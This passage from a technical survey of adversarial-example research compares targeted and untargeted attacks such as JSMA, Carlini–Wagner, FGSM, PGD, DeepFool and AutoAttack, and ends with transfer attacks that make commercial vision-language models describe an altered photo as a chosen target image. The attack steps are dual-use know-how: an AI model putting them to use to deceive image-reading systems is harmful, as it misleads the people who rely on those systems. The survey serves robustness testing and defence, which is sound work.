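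3. Discard every pair unless $\alpha_{pq} > 0$ and $\beta_{pq} < 0$, so that brightening both pixels raises the target and lowers its rivals in total. Choose the remaining pair with the largest $-\alpha_{pq}\beta_{pq}$.
4. Turn both pixels fully white and remove them from the search.
5. Recompute the derivatives and repeat until the network gives the target label, the number of changed pixels reaches a limit, or no pixels remain.

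The attack uses pairs of pixels because few single pixels pass the test in step 3. Papernot and colleagues give the example of a pixel with a target derivative of 5 and a rival total of 0.1, which fails because it also raises the rivals slightly. A second pixel, with values of −0.5 and −6, fails because it lowers the target. Their sums are 4.5 and −5.9, so the pair passes.

JSMA always makes the largest change it can. If an attacker applied it to the three-class example one input at a time, with B as the target, $x_2$ would score 16 and $x_1$ would score 0. JSMA would then raise $x_2$ from 0.5 to 1. Raising it to 0.7 would have been enough, but the $L_0$ distance is 1 either way.

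Papernot and colleagues attacked 30,000 images of digits, targeting all nine wrong labels for each image and changing up to 14.5% of the pixels. The attack succeeded in 97.1% of the 270,000 attempts, and successful attempts changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784. The digit 1 was among the hardest targets, which makes sense because the attack can only add white. A version that turns pixels black instead succeeded only 64.7% of the time.

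JSMA has two weaknesses. It never undoes a change to a pixel, even if later changes make that one unnecessary. It also gives all the other classes equal weight. Carlini and Wagner point out that if changing a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 but the least likely class's by 15, the attack won't change it, although the least likely class may have no chance of being predicted.

The search over pairs also takes a lot of computation. An image of a digit has about 307,000 pairs of pixels, but the ImageNet photographs Carlini and Wagner used, at 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, would need about $2^{36}$ operations, or 70 billion, at every step. They could not run JSMA on these photographs, and removing the search over pairs sharply reduced its success rate.

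### Removing pixels instead of adding them

Carlini and Wagner attack $L_0$ from the other end. They let every pixel change at first, then rule out the least useful ones:

1. Run the $L_2$ attack on the pixels that may still change. Start the weight $c$ at a very low value, such as $10^{-4}$, and double it until the attack succeeds.
2. At the resulting adversarial example, compute the gradient $g$ of the margin loss. For each pixel, multiply $g_i$ by the change $\delta_i$. The product estimates how much that pixel has contributed to lowering the loss.
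3. Return the pixel with the smallest contribution to its original value and forbid any further change to it.
4. Repeat, starting from the previous solution to save time, until the $L_2$ attack fails. The last success is the answer.

As printed, the formula for step 3 picks the smallest signed product. Useful pixels have negative products, so this would remove the *most* useful pixel, and the explanation in words must be the intended version. Ignoring the gradient and removing the pixel with the smallest change instead led to final perturbations with 1.5 times as many pixels.

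For target B in the example, the $L_2$ attack returns $(-0.1, +0.1)$, and both inputs contribute equally. If the attacker rules out $x_1$, the next round returns $(0, +0.2)$. Ruling out $x_2$ as well would leave no inputs to change, so the attack stops with one input changed. On a real network, this procedure finds a set of inputs from which it can remove nothing more, but a different set might be smaller.

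Carlini and Wagner compared the two approaches on the first 1,000 MNIST test images. They ran JSMA on both the logits and the softmax probabilities. The table gives the mean number of pixels changed.

| Target class | C&W $L_0$ | JSMA on logits | JSMA on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest for each image | 8.5 | 20 | 17 |
| Random | 16 | 56 | 45 |
| Hardest for each image | 33 | 180 | 100 |

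These attacks always succeeded, except that JSMA on logits succeeded 98% of the time for the hardest targets. JSMA's averages are higher here than the 32 pixels Papernot and colleagues reported, probably because Carlini and Wagner counted a success however many pixels it took, while Papernot and colleagues stopped at 14.5% of pixels. The networks also differed. On ImageNet, the C&W attack always succeeded for a random target and changed an average of 410 of 89,401 pixels (less than 0.5%). On the smaller datasets, it ran two to ten times slower than an optimised JSMA.

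### A shrinking limit for $L_\infty$

To stop the oscillation under $L_\infty$, Carlini and Wagner penalise all the large changes at once. They set a threshold $\tau$, which starts at 1, and minimise

$$c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \sum_i \big(|\delta_i| - \tau\big)^+$$

(They print $\delta_i$ without the absolute value, which would leave large negative changes unpenalised.) A pixel adds to the second term only if its change exceeds $\tau$. If the attack succeeds with every change below $\tau$, they multiply $\tau$ by 0.9 and continue from the current solution. Otherwise they stop. They find $c$ by doubling, as in the $L_0$ attack.

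With target B in the example, $\tau$ falls from 1 to 0.109 in 21 reductions. The attacker can still bring B level with A at that threshold by changing both inputs by 0.1, but the next threshold, 0.098, is too small. Because of the reduction factor, the answer can be up to about 10% larger than necessary even if every round of optimisation is perfect.

For random targets, the average $L_\infty$ distance was 0.16 on MNIST, 0.013 on CIFAR-10 and 0.006 on ImageNet. Carlini and Wagner describe the ImageNet attacks as so successful that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel is enough to produce any desired label. This changes each pixel by one brightness level in 256, which nobody could see. Their averages suggest that this holds for only some images and targets. One level is about 0.004, which matches their average for untargeted attacks, but a random target took about 1.5 levels and the least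 likely target about 2.5. Flipping the lowest bit is also more restrictive than changing a pixel by one level, because it can only raise an even value and lower an odd one.

### Later minimum-norm attacks

DDN, the $L_2$ attack by Rony and colleagues that doesn't search over $c$, is also much faster than the C&W attack on large photographs. Untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images took under ten minutes with DDN and over 35 hours with C&W, which also found larger perturbations. The quick version of DDN failed on 0.4% of the images. After 1,000 steps, DDN reached a mean distance of 0.84 for random targets and 1.22 for the least likely targets, compared with the 0.96 and 2.22 that Carlini and Wagner had reported.

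DDN adjusts the length of the perturbation by 5% at a time because a hundred 5% reductions shrink it from 1 to 0.006, just small enough to find an adversarial example that differs from the original by one brightness level in one pixel.

Pintor and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, applied a similar idea to $L_0$, $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$. *HO-FMN* (2024) describes their attack, FMN, as alternating between two steps. One step reduces the limit $\epsilon$ as long as the current image is adversarial, and the other moves the perturbation towards misclassification within that limit. $\epsilon$ starts at infinity, so it does not constrain the first steps.

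*σ-zero* (2024) returned to gradient descent for $L_0$ by replacing the count of changed inputs with a smooth approximation, such as $\sum_i \delta_i^2/(\delta_i^2 + \sigma)$ with a small $\sigma$. Each term is zero for an unchanged input and close to 1 for a clearly changed one, but it rises smoothly in between, so an optimiser can follow its gradient.

Even a good gradient can mislead an $L_0$ attack, because it predicts only the effect of small changes, and turning a pixel from black to white is a large one. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measured the correlation between the predicted and true change in margin when an attack adds a pixel. It was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 networks hardened against other kinds of attack, and between −0.21 and 0.04 on five ImageNet networks. JSMA relies on the same kind of prediction without checking it.

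The attack in that paper, GRS, uses the gradient only to choose which changes to try. At each step it swaps some changed pixels for new ones, favouring those with a high gradient ranking, and sets each new pixel to an extreme value according to the gradient's sign. It keeps the swap only if the loss falls. When GRS accepted every swap instead, the attack failed on 9 to 29 percentage points more of the images. In 17 of 18 settings, GRS was stronger than sparse-AutoAttack, the standard combination of three $L_0$ attacks, or within one point of it, with less than half the maximum computation.

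By 2026, researchers testing a defence usually combine several attacks. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) used a greedy procedure to divide a fixed number of passes through the network among seven minimum-norm attacks. The procedure relied mostly on σ-zero for $L_0$, and on a minimum-norm version of APGD, a gradient attack that normally works within a fixed perturbation budget, for $L_1$ and $L_\infty$. DDN was available for $L_2$, but the procedure gave it no passes and used newer methods instead.

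These comparisons count any misclassification as a success, so they don't show which attack is best at forcing a particular label. Targeted runs were still useful for untargeted testing. Scionis and colleagues aimed some runs at each image's nine most probable wrong classes, and in the largest combinations these runs received 5,200 of 12,000 passes for $L_0$, 4,700 for $L_2$, 100 for $L_\infty$ and none for $L_1$. A targeted search can apparently find close adversarial examples that an untargeted search misses, but how often depends on the norm.

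### Distance and human perception

Norms are a poor measure of whether a person would notice a change or still see the same object, although that is the usual justification for a small budget. Suppose a digit contains a vertical white stroke 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide. A reader would hardly notice if the stroke moved one pixel to the right, but that change has a size of 40 in $L_0$, 6.3 in $L_2$ and 1 in $L_\infty$. The C&W attacks on MNIST needed only 16, 1.76 and 0.16 on average to force a randomly chosen label.

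A limit on the norm can also allow perturbations that change what a person sees. Rony and colleagues trained a network to resist their attack, and some of the perturbations that then changed its prediction turned one digit into another, such as a 0 into a 6. An image that a person would read as a 6 isn't an adversarial example if the network also classifies it as a 6.

People can notice a change to an image and still recognise the object in it. Papernot and colleagues ran a study with 349 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked only whether each image showed a digit and which one. Participants read 95.3% of the unaltered digits correctly, about 90% of those with up to 14.29% of their pixels changed, and 71% of those with more changed. These results show that the digits stayed legible. They do not support Papernot and colleagues' conclusion that people cannot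 perceive the perturbations. White specks on a black background are easy to see, and Carlini and Wagner describe even their own $L_0$ attacks on MNIST, which change far fewer pixels, as visually noticeable.

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to $L_p$ norms, and *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) cites work on two of them. The Wasserstein distance measures how much brightness has to move and how far, so shifting a stroke by one pixel counts as a small change. Spatial transformation attacks bend the image slightly instead of changing the brightness of pixels in place. According to *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025), some sparse attacks instead combine norms, limiting $L_\infty$ as well as the number of changed pixels to keep each change inconspicuous.

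In *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018) define adversarial examples so that a person must assign the altered image to the same class as the original. An optimiser can't evaluate that condition, so in practice they keep the perturbation small instead. They measure it relative to the size of the input, so changing 30 of 784 pixels counts as 0.038.

Defenders of norms mostly concede that norms do not fully capture human perception. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance metric matches human judgement perfectly and leave a better one to future work. Rony and colleagues call a differentiable measure of perceptual similarity an open problem, and note that computer vision already uses $L_2$ widely, for example to compare methods of image compression. The argument for norms is practical, since an attacker can compute a norm exactly and optimise it, and two laboratories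 using the same norm can compare their results. Comparison is already hard because, as Cinà and colleagues observe, each new attack appears to outperform its predecessors, but the experiments use different settings and amounts of computation.

Norms are useful for comparing attacks, but a network that resists perturbations in one norm may not resist them in another. In the GRS experiments, five CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist $L_\infty$ perturbations classified only 3.1% to 8.5% of images correctly when an attacker could change 20 of the 1,024 pixels. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 defended CIFAR-10 networks and found that the best under $L_\infty$ came 13th under $L_0$, 14th under $L_1$ and 16th under $L_2$. Even within $L_2$, 17 networks moved by at least five places as the budget changed. The researchers therefore recommend reporting accuracy across a range of budgets and in several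 norms.

### What a norm means for an agent

An Atari agent's four stacked frames contain 28,224 numbers. An $L_\infty$ budget limits the change to each number separately. If the attacker changes every number by the full budget, the $L_2$ distance is 168 times that budget, so a change of 0.001 per number gives an $L_2$ distance of 0.168. An $L_0$ budget counts a spot on the screen once for each frame in which it is changed, so up to four times.

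Each frame also stays in the stack for four decisions. An attacker who can rewrite the whole stack at every decision can show the agent four different versions of the same frame, while one who tampers with the video feed must choose one version when the frame arrives. The same $\epsilon$ therefore gives the first attacker more freedom. In both cases, $\epsilon$ limits how much the attacker can change each observation, but not how many observations the attacker can change in an episode.

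The visibility of a perturbation matters less here than it does for photographs. The attack changes only the agent's observation, so a person watching the screen would see nothing unusual, however large the perturbation was. Only a person or detection program that inspected the agent's input could notice the changes.

For a simulated robot, the observation is usually a short list of joint angles and speeds, not an image. Researchers often standardise each reading by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. A budget of $\epsilon = 0.3$ in $L_\infty$ then lets the attacker shift every reading by up to 0.3 standard deviations. For a knee angle with a standard deviation of 30 degrees, that is up to 9 degrees. For a joint that barely moves, it might be a fraction of a degree.

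Whether 0.3 is small therefore depends on the robot. The natural comparison is with a real sensor's error, but standardising scales each reading by how much it varies during normal movement. A norm also treats the readings as unrelated, although a joint's speed determines how its angle changes over time. An attacker can stay well within the budget and still report a speed that contradicts the angles, but a simple consistency check could detect the mismatch.

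## How targeted optimisation compares with untargeted gradient attacks

The C&W attack looks for the smallest perturbation that forces a chosen label, and its full search can take tens of thousands of gradient computations per image. The best-known gradient attacks solve an easier problem, in which the perturbation only has to stay within a preset limit $\epsilon$, usually in $L_\infty$, and any wrong label counts as a success. They raise the loss for the correct label as far as the limit allows, and the fastest of them needs only one gradient computation.

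### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues based the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) on their argument that deep networks behave almost linearly. The attack changes every pixel by the full $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Only the sign of each pixel's gradient matters, because an $L_\infty$ budget allows the same change to every pixel, regardless of the size of its gradient.

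To make the attack targeted, the attacker replaces the correct label $y$ with the target $t$ and subtracts the step instead of adding it. The step now lowers the loss for the target:

$$x' = x - \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, t)\big)$$

In the three-class example, the input $(0.7, 0.5)$ has the label A, and the gradient of the loss for A is about $(-1.37, +1.14)$. An untargeted step with $\epsilon = 0.15$ therefore lowers $x_1$ and raises $x_2$, which gives $(0.55, 0.65)$. The logits there are 2.2, 2.6 and −0.8, so the label is B. The formula doesn't include a target, but the step leads to B because B starts with a probability of 0.30, against 0.02 for C, so it contributes most of the gradient. A larger budget moves the input further into B and never to C.

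For target C, the targeted step lowers both inputs. With $\epsilon = 0.15$, it reaches $(0.55, 0.35)$, where the label is still A. It succeeds only when $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.3. For target B, the targeted step is the same as the untargeted one.

FGSM is exact for a linear model with two classes and only approximate for deep networks, but Goodfellow and colleagues found that it worked well on them. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, a deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ on CIFAR-10, the error rate was 87%.

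### Taking many small steps

The gradient at the original image may be a poor guide by the end of a long step. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore divided the step into many small ones and recomputed the gradient after each:

$$x_{k+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x_k + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_k, y)\big)\Big)$$

Clipping keeps every pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value and between black and white. Kurakin and colleagues set $\alpha$ to one brightness level out of 256 and took ten steps when $\epsilon$ was 8 levels.

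Kurakin and colleagues also introduced a targeted form, with the same change of label and sign as in FGSM. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them very similar, so an untargeted attack may only make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. To get more interesting errors, they targeted the class that the network considered least likely for each image. This attack made Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, misclassify most images even at fairly small budgets. FGSM only halved the accuracy at small budgets, and raising the budget to 32 levels hardly helped. These results show that aiming at an unlikely class is a good way to cause errors, but Kurakin and colleagues did not measure how often the network gave the chosen label.

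*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) popularised a form of projected gradient descent (PGD) that takes the same steps but starts from a random point within the budget. The attacker can repeat it from many starting points and keep the best result. After every step, the projection moves the input back to the nearest allowed point. In $L_\infty$ this is the clipping above, and in $L_2$ it shortens any perturbation longer than $\epsilon$ to length $\epsilon$.

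*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for testing defences. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find a much higher loss. They ran PGD on a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, from 100,000 random starting points per image. The runs ended at many points that were far apart but had very similar losses. However, all the runs maximised cross-entropy, so they provide little evidence about attacks that maximise something else.

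### DeepFool

FGSM and PGD use whatever budget the attacker gives them. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, instead looked for the smallest perturbation that changes the label at all. At each step, their attack treats the network as linear and estimates how far away the boundary with every other class is:

$$d_k = \frac{|Z_k(x) - Z_y(x)|}{\|w_k\|_2}, \qquad w_k = \nabla Z_k(x) - \nabla Z_y(x)$$

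It then moves straight to the nearest boundary, using the class $k$ with the smallest $d_k$:

$$\delta = \frac{|Z_k(x) - Z_y(x)|}{\|w_k\|_2^2}\, w_k$$

DeepFool repeats both calculations at the new point until the label changes, and makes the total perturbation 2% longer to ensure that it crosses the boundary. In the three-class example, the distances are 0.141 for B and 0.402 for C. DeepFool reaches $(0.6, 0.6)$ in one step, and this step is the exact minimum perturbation because the example is linear.

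For the $L_\infty$ norm, DeepFool divides by the sum of the absolute values of $w_k$ and moves every pixel by the same amount in the direction of $\text{sign}(w_k)$. This resembles an FGSM step, except that DeepFool calculates the step length itself.

DeepFool cannot be made targeted by changing a sign alone, but an attacker could fix $k$ to the target class instead of choosing the nearest one. A later attack called FAB does this in its targeted version.

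On GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, the $L_2$ norm of DeepFool's perturbations averaged about 0.2% of the image's, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. The comparison favours DeepFool because FGSM doesn't minimise the $L_2$ norm, and because the same FGSM budget applied to all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. DeepFool's perturbations were also 4% to 23% smaller than those of the L-BFGS attack, which does minimise the $L_2$ norm. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image and L-BFGS took over 50.

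### Results on ImageNet

Carlini and Wagner compared their attacks with all three methods on 1,000 photographs that Inception v3 classified correctly. For FGSM and its iterative form, they searched for the smallest $\epsilon$ that worked on each image. The table gives the mean distance over successful attacks, with the success rate in brackets.

| Attack | Norm | Untargeted | Average target | Least likely target |
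|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | $L_\infty$ | 0.004 (100%) | 0.064 (2%) | none (0%) |
| Iterative FGSM | $L_\infty$ | 0.004 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) | 0.03 (98%) |
| C&W | $L_\infty$ | 0.004 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) | 0.01 (100%) |
| DeepFool | $L_2$ | 0.91 (100%) | not applicable | not applicable |
| C&W | $L_2$ | 0.32 (100%) | 0.96 (100%) | 2.22 (100%) |

The untargeted $L_\infty$ results are identical to three decimal places, but the methods differ greatly when the attack must produce a chosen label. FGSM almost never reaches an average target on ImageNet, although it did so 42% of the time on MNIST and 51% on CIFAR-10, which have only ten classes each. The iterative form, which takes many small steps, reaches 99% with the same cross-entropy loss, so FGSM fails mainly because it takes a single step. The C&W attack changes the image less than the iterative form does, with a distance 40% shorter for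 an average target and about two thirds shorter for the least likely one.

Carlini and Wagner's result for untargeted FGSM, a 100% success rate at an average distance of about 0.004, looks too good. Kurakin and colleagues ran FGSM on the same network with twice that budget, and the network still classified about half as many images correctly as it did without an attack. Searching for the best $\epsilon$ for each image would help FGSM, but probably not enough to explain the difference. It is also unclear what Carlini and Wagner mean by "untargeted" here. They write that they approximated the easiest target by trying 100 random classes, in which case one of the other 899 may be reachable with a smaller change.

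In $L_2$, an average target requires three times as much distortion as an untargeted attack, and the least likely target requires seven times as much. The differences are larger in $L_0$, where the mean is 48 pixels for an untargeted attack, 410 for an average target and 5,200 for the least likely one. Choosing the label adds less distortion when there are fewer classes. On CIFAR-10, the $L_2$ distance rises from 0.17 for the easiest target to 0.33 for an average one, and on MNIST it rises only from 1.36 to 1.76. One would expect this, because the gap between the nearest wrong class and a typical one is likely to be larger among 999 wrong classes than among nine.

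In one of Carlini and Wagner's own tests, iterative FGSM did slightly better than their attack, although they state in their abstract that their attacks are often much more effective than earlier ones and "never worse". For the easiest target on CIFAR-10, both attacks always succeeded, but the mean $L_\infty$ distance was 0.0078 for iterative FGSM and 0.0092 for theirs. The difference is only about a third of a brightness level. Their attack lowers its limit on the pixel changes by 10% at a time, which could explain part of the difference but not all.

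### Running time

FGSM computes one gradient per image, and iterative FGSM computes one per step. DeepFool computes a gradient for every class it considers at every step, and took about ten times as long as FGSM on GoogLeNet (800 milliseconds against 80). Carlini and Wagner estimate that their $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks are typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier attacks, and 10 times slower than iterative FGSM. They give no exact times because they wrote some of the attacks to process hundreds of images at once and others to process one at a time.

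None of the attacks took longer than a few minutes per image. That is fast enough to alter one photograph, but training a network on adversarial examples requires new ones throughout training, and an attacker who wants to mislead an agent during a game may have only a fraction of a second per frame. In those cases, FGSM or a few steps of PGD may be the only practical choice.

### Whether untargeted attacks are strictly weaker

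Carlini and Wagner left untargeted attacks out of most of their work because they consider them "strictly less powerful" than targeted ones. This is correct if both attacks are perfect and there are more than two classes, since running the targeted attack on every wrong label also finds the closest error. A perfect untargeted attack finds only the closest error, so in the three-class example it finds B but doesn't show how to reach C.

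Real attacks are approximate, so whether targeting helps to find errors depends on how the attacker uses it. A single run towards a random label is a poor way to find an error, as FGSM's 2% success rate shows. Running an attack towards many labels usually finds more errors than running it without a target, even when the attacker only wants the network to be wrong.

Croce and Hein compared untargeted and targeted versions of the same attacks on networks trained to resist attack. The untargeted version ran from five random starting points, while the targeted version ran once for each of the image's nine highest-scoring wrong classes. With their own version of PGD, the targeted runs left fewer images correctly classified on 35 of 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet. With FAB, they did so on 29 of 32. The difference was usually a few percentage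 points, but on one network accuracy was 48.4% under the untargeted attack and 35.9% under the targeted one. The comparison somewhat favours the targeted attacks, which had nine runs per image instead of five.

On MNIST, by contrast, the untargeted version of Croce and Hein's attack was stronger than the targeted one on six of nine networks, and the untargeted version of FAB was stronger on eight, though mostly by less than two points.

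### Why trying every target finds more errors

Suppose the three-class example starts from $(0.6, 0.25)$ instead, with logits of 2.4, 1.0 and 0.6, and the attacker has an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.16. B is the strongest rival, so an untargeted attack lowers $x_1$ and raises $x_2$ until it uses up the budget at $(0.44, 0.41)$. The logits are then 1.76, 1.64 and 0.6. The label is still A, and no small step within the budget improves the result.

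An attack aimed at C succeeds by lowering both inputs to reach $(0.44, 0.09)$, where the logits for A, B and C are 1.76, 0.36 and 1.88. C starts further behind A than B does, but each 0.01 of budget closes C's gap by 0.12 and B's by only 0.08. The untargeted attack fails because it follows whichever of B and C is ahead at the start.

Random starting points help but don't guarantee success. If the attack maximises the margin between the strongest rival and A, about a third of the starting points within the budget lead to C, so two random starts succeed about 57% of the time. Two targeted runs, one for each wrong class, always succeed.

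Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, turned this idea into an attack called MultiTargeted. Each run of PGD maximises the difference $Z_t - Z_y$ for a different wrong class $t$. They proved that if the network is linear within the budget, one run per wrong class always finds the best possible attack, because each logit difference is then linear and following its gradient leads to its maximum from any starting point. An untargeted attack maximises the largest of these differences, which can have several separate peaks, and following the gradient leads only to the nearest one.

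In a million trials with random linear classifiers of three classes, ordinary PGD with two random starts found 96.2% of the possible errors. When only one of the two wrong classes was within reach, it found 92.4%. A network that resists attacks well tends to have few wrong classes within reach, so ordinary PGD is most likely to miss errors on the networks that look most robust.

In Gowal and colleagues' tests, the gains were smaller on real networks. With the same number of gradient computations, PGD with 180 random starts reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to 44.51%, and MultiTargeted reduced it to 44.05%. On another defended CIFAR-10 network, the figures were 53.70% and 53.07%. More random starts barely helped ordinary PGD, and MultiTargeted with a single start per class did better than PGD with hundreds of starts.

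On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, ordinary PGD did slightly better than MultiTargeted, reducing accuracy to 88.21% rather than 88.43%. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to the network's gradients, which vary a lot within the budget, making random starts matter more than the choice of target. By contrast, they explain, the gradients of the CIFAR-10 networks vary little, so the linear argument nearly applies. This explanation fits their finding that MultiTargeted worked better on a smaller MNIST network that behaved more linearly.

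MultiTargeted still has an untargeted goal. Maximising $Z_t - Z_y$ only pushes $t$ above the correct class, and a third class may still score highest. Gowal and colleagues count that as a success, so their figures do not measure how easily an attacker could force a particular label.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined targeted and untargeted attacks into AutoAttack, a standard test that needs no tuning. They had identified PGD's fixed step size and its use of cross-entropy as weaknesses. Their replacement, APGD, begins with steps of $2\epsilon$ and checks its progress at set iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.

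AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image and counts a success if any of them works:

- APGD with cross-entropy, untargeted.
- APGD with a targeted loss, aimed at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn. The loss is a version of Croce and Hein's rescaled margin, with the target's logit in place of the strongest rival's.
- The targeted version of FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation, aimed at the same nine classes. The untargeted version needs a gradient for every class at every step, which is too expensive with 1,000 classes.
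- Square Attack, a black-box method that searches at random with up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published defences that don't use randomness. Accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported in all but one case, and more than ten percentage points lower in 13 cases.

Much of this improvement came from the loss function rather than from trying several targets. One CIFAR-10 network classified 89.5% of images correctly when the attack used cross-entropy. An untargeted attack with Croce and Hein's loss reduced this to 0.5%, so the targeted runs could lower it very little further. On another network, changing the loss reduced accuracy from 56.6% to 48.4%, and adding targets reduced it further to 35.9%. The cross-entropy attack ran only once per image, so the effect of the loss may be slightly smaller than these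 figures suggest.

### Transfer of the chosen label

When an attacker can't compute the victim's gradients, the perturbation has to transfer from another model. A targeted attack transfers only if the victim gives the same wrong label as that model, whereas any wrong label is enough for an untargeted attack. Carlini and Wagner measured both kinds of transfer between two MNIST networks, and nearly all the adversarial examples transferred once the confidence parameter $\kappa$ reached 20. The conditions were unusually favourable because the networks had the same design and had learned the same ten digits.

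Targeted attacks transferred much less well between large networks with different designs. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) chose 100 ImageNet photographs that five networks all classified correctly, and picked target labels with meanings far from the correct ones. They attacked one network at a time and tested the results on the other four. Between 61% and 95% of the untargeted adversarial examples caused an error on another network, but the targeted ones almost never made another network output the target label.

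Even the untargeted examples needed large perturbations. The typical change was about 23 brightness levels per pixel, or 9% of the full range, and examples with changes below 2 levels transferred poorly.

Liu and colleagues found that their networks' gradients are almost at right angles to each other, so the best direction for changing one network's output has little effect on another's. But the boundaries between classes align well, which may explain why untargeted attacks transfer between networks more easily than targeted ones. A large perturbation that takes an image out of the correct class on one network is likely to do so on the others, but which of the other 999 classes it enters depends much more on the network.

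*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) also found that strong targeted transfer is rare. The expected rate of targeted transfer averaged 0.02 and never exceeded 0.6 for any starting point. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) proposes that the more specific the target, the less often it transfers. An attack on CIFAR-10 has to produce one of ten labels, while an attack on a speech recogniser has to produce one exact transcription, out of about $10^{26}$ possibilities for just five English words.

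How well a chosen label transfers also depends heavily on which networks the attacker uses. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) reports success rates for random targets with the cross-entropy loss, before and after an extra stage that fine-tunes the finished adversarial example:

| Made on | Tested on | Cross-entropy alone | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 44.9% | 66.3% |
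| ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 30.5% | 60.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | 3.9% | 13.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | 19.0% | 50.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | 11.3% | 50.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 | 2.3% | 16.2% |

Adversarial examples made on ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121 work much less often on Inception-v3. Those made on ResNet-50 work on DenseNet-121 more than twice as often as the reverse. Zhao and colleagues' loss, which raises the target's logit directly, gives a better starting point than cross-entropy, so fine-tuning adds less. It raised the success rate from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 by about ten percentage points, but still almost doubled the rate on Inception-v3.

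Liu and colleagues had already found another remedy in 2016 by searching for one perturbation that works on several networks at once. A perturbation that produces the chosen label on all of them is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of any one. This was the first method to make a large proportion of targeted examples transfer with their chosen label. Some also worked on Clarifai.com, a commercial image recognition service, although the attackers knew nothing about its model or training data and its labels were very different from ImageNet's.

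### Commercial vision-language models

Recent work on transfer mostly attacks vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in ordinary text. An encoder first turns the image into lists of numbers called features, which the language model uses to produce its answer. Because the model doesn't choose from a fixed list of labels, the attacker picks a target image and tries to make the model describe the original photograph as if it were the target.

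For a commercial model, the attacker can't compute gradients through the real encoder and uses several public ones instead, such as CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. If $f_m$ is the $m$-th public encoder and $D_m$ measures the difference between two sets of features, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon}\ \sum_m D_m\big(f_m(x+\delta),\ f_m(x_{\text{target}})\big)$$

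and submits the result to the commercial model. The attack works if the commercial model's encoder finds the same two images similar.

In the title of their 2025 paper on M-Attack, Li and colleagues reported a success rate of over 90% against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) extends targeted transfer to universal perturbations. A universal perturbation works on many photographs, so the attacker doesn't have to run a new optimisation for each one.

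Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, argue that earlier attacks transfer poorly because they match only one summary of the whole image. Their attack also compares parts of the images:

1. It makes several copies of the altered photograph with random changes in brightness and colour balance, so that the perturbation does not depend on exact pixel values.
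2. It moves each encoder's summary of the altered photograph towards its summary of the target.
3. It groups the features of small patches into clusters and matches the clusters of the two images. Where a cluster has no good counterpart, the attack relaxes the match, since forcing one could produce a misleading gradient.
4. It adjusts the weight of each encoder during the attack, according to how quickly the match on that encoder is improving.

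In October 2026, Jia and colleagues reported that their attack outperformed earlier transfer attacks on public and commercial models. In their examples, commercial models described an altered photograph as if it were the target image, even though the attacker had no access to the models' encoders.

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) finds that direct transfer is less effective against commercial models than against public ones, because commercial models' encoders differ more from the public ones. For its tests on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4, it therefore combined several public models and randomly varied the input during the attack.

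Success rates are also harder to compare here than for classifiers. A classifier either gives the target label or doesn't, but someone has to judge whether a written description matches a target image. If the target shows a dog on a beach, a description that mentions only an animal outdoors could count as a success under a loose standard but not a strict one. A success rate like the one announced for M-Attack is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how strictly the researchers judged the descriptions.

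## Defences for classifiers and how targeted attacks test them

Carlini and Wagner tested defensive distillation, a classifier training method that had seemed to stop targeted attacks almost completely, and their attack broke it. Many later defences failed for a similar reason. They hid the gradients that attackers use to find adversarial examples but did not remove the examples themselves.

### Defensive distillation

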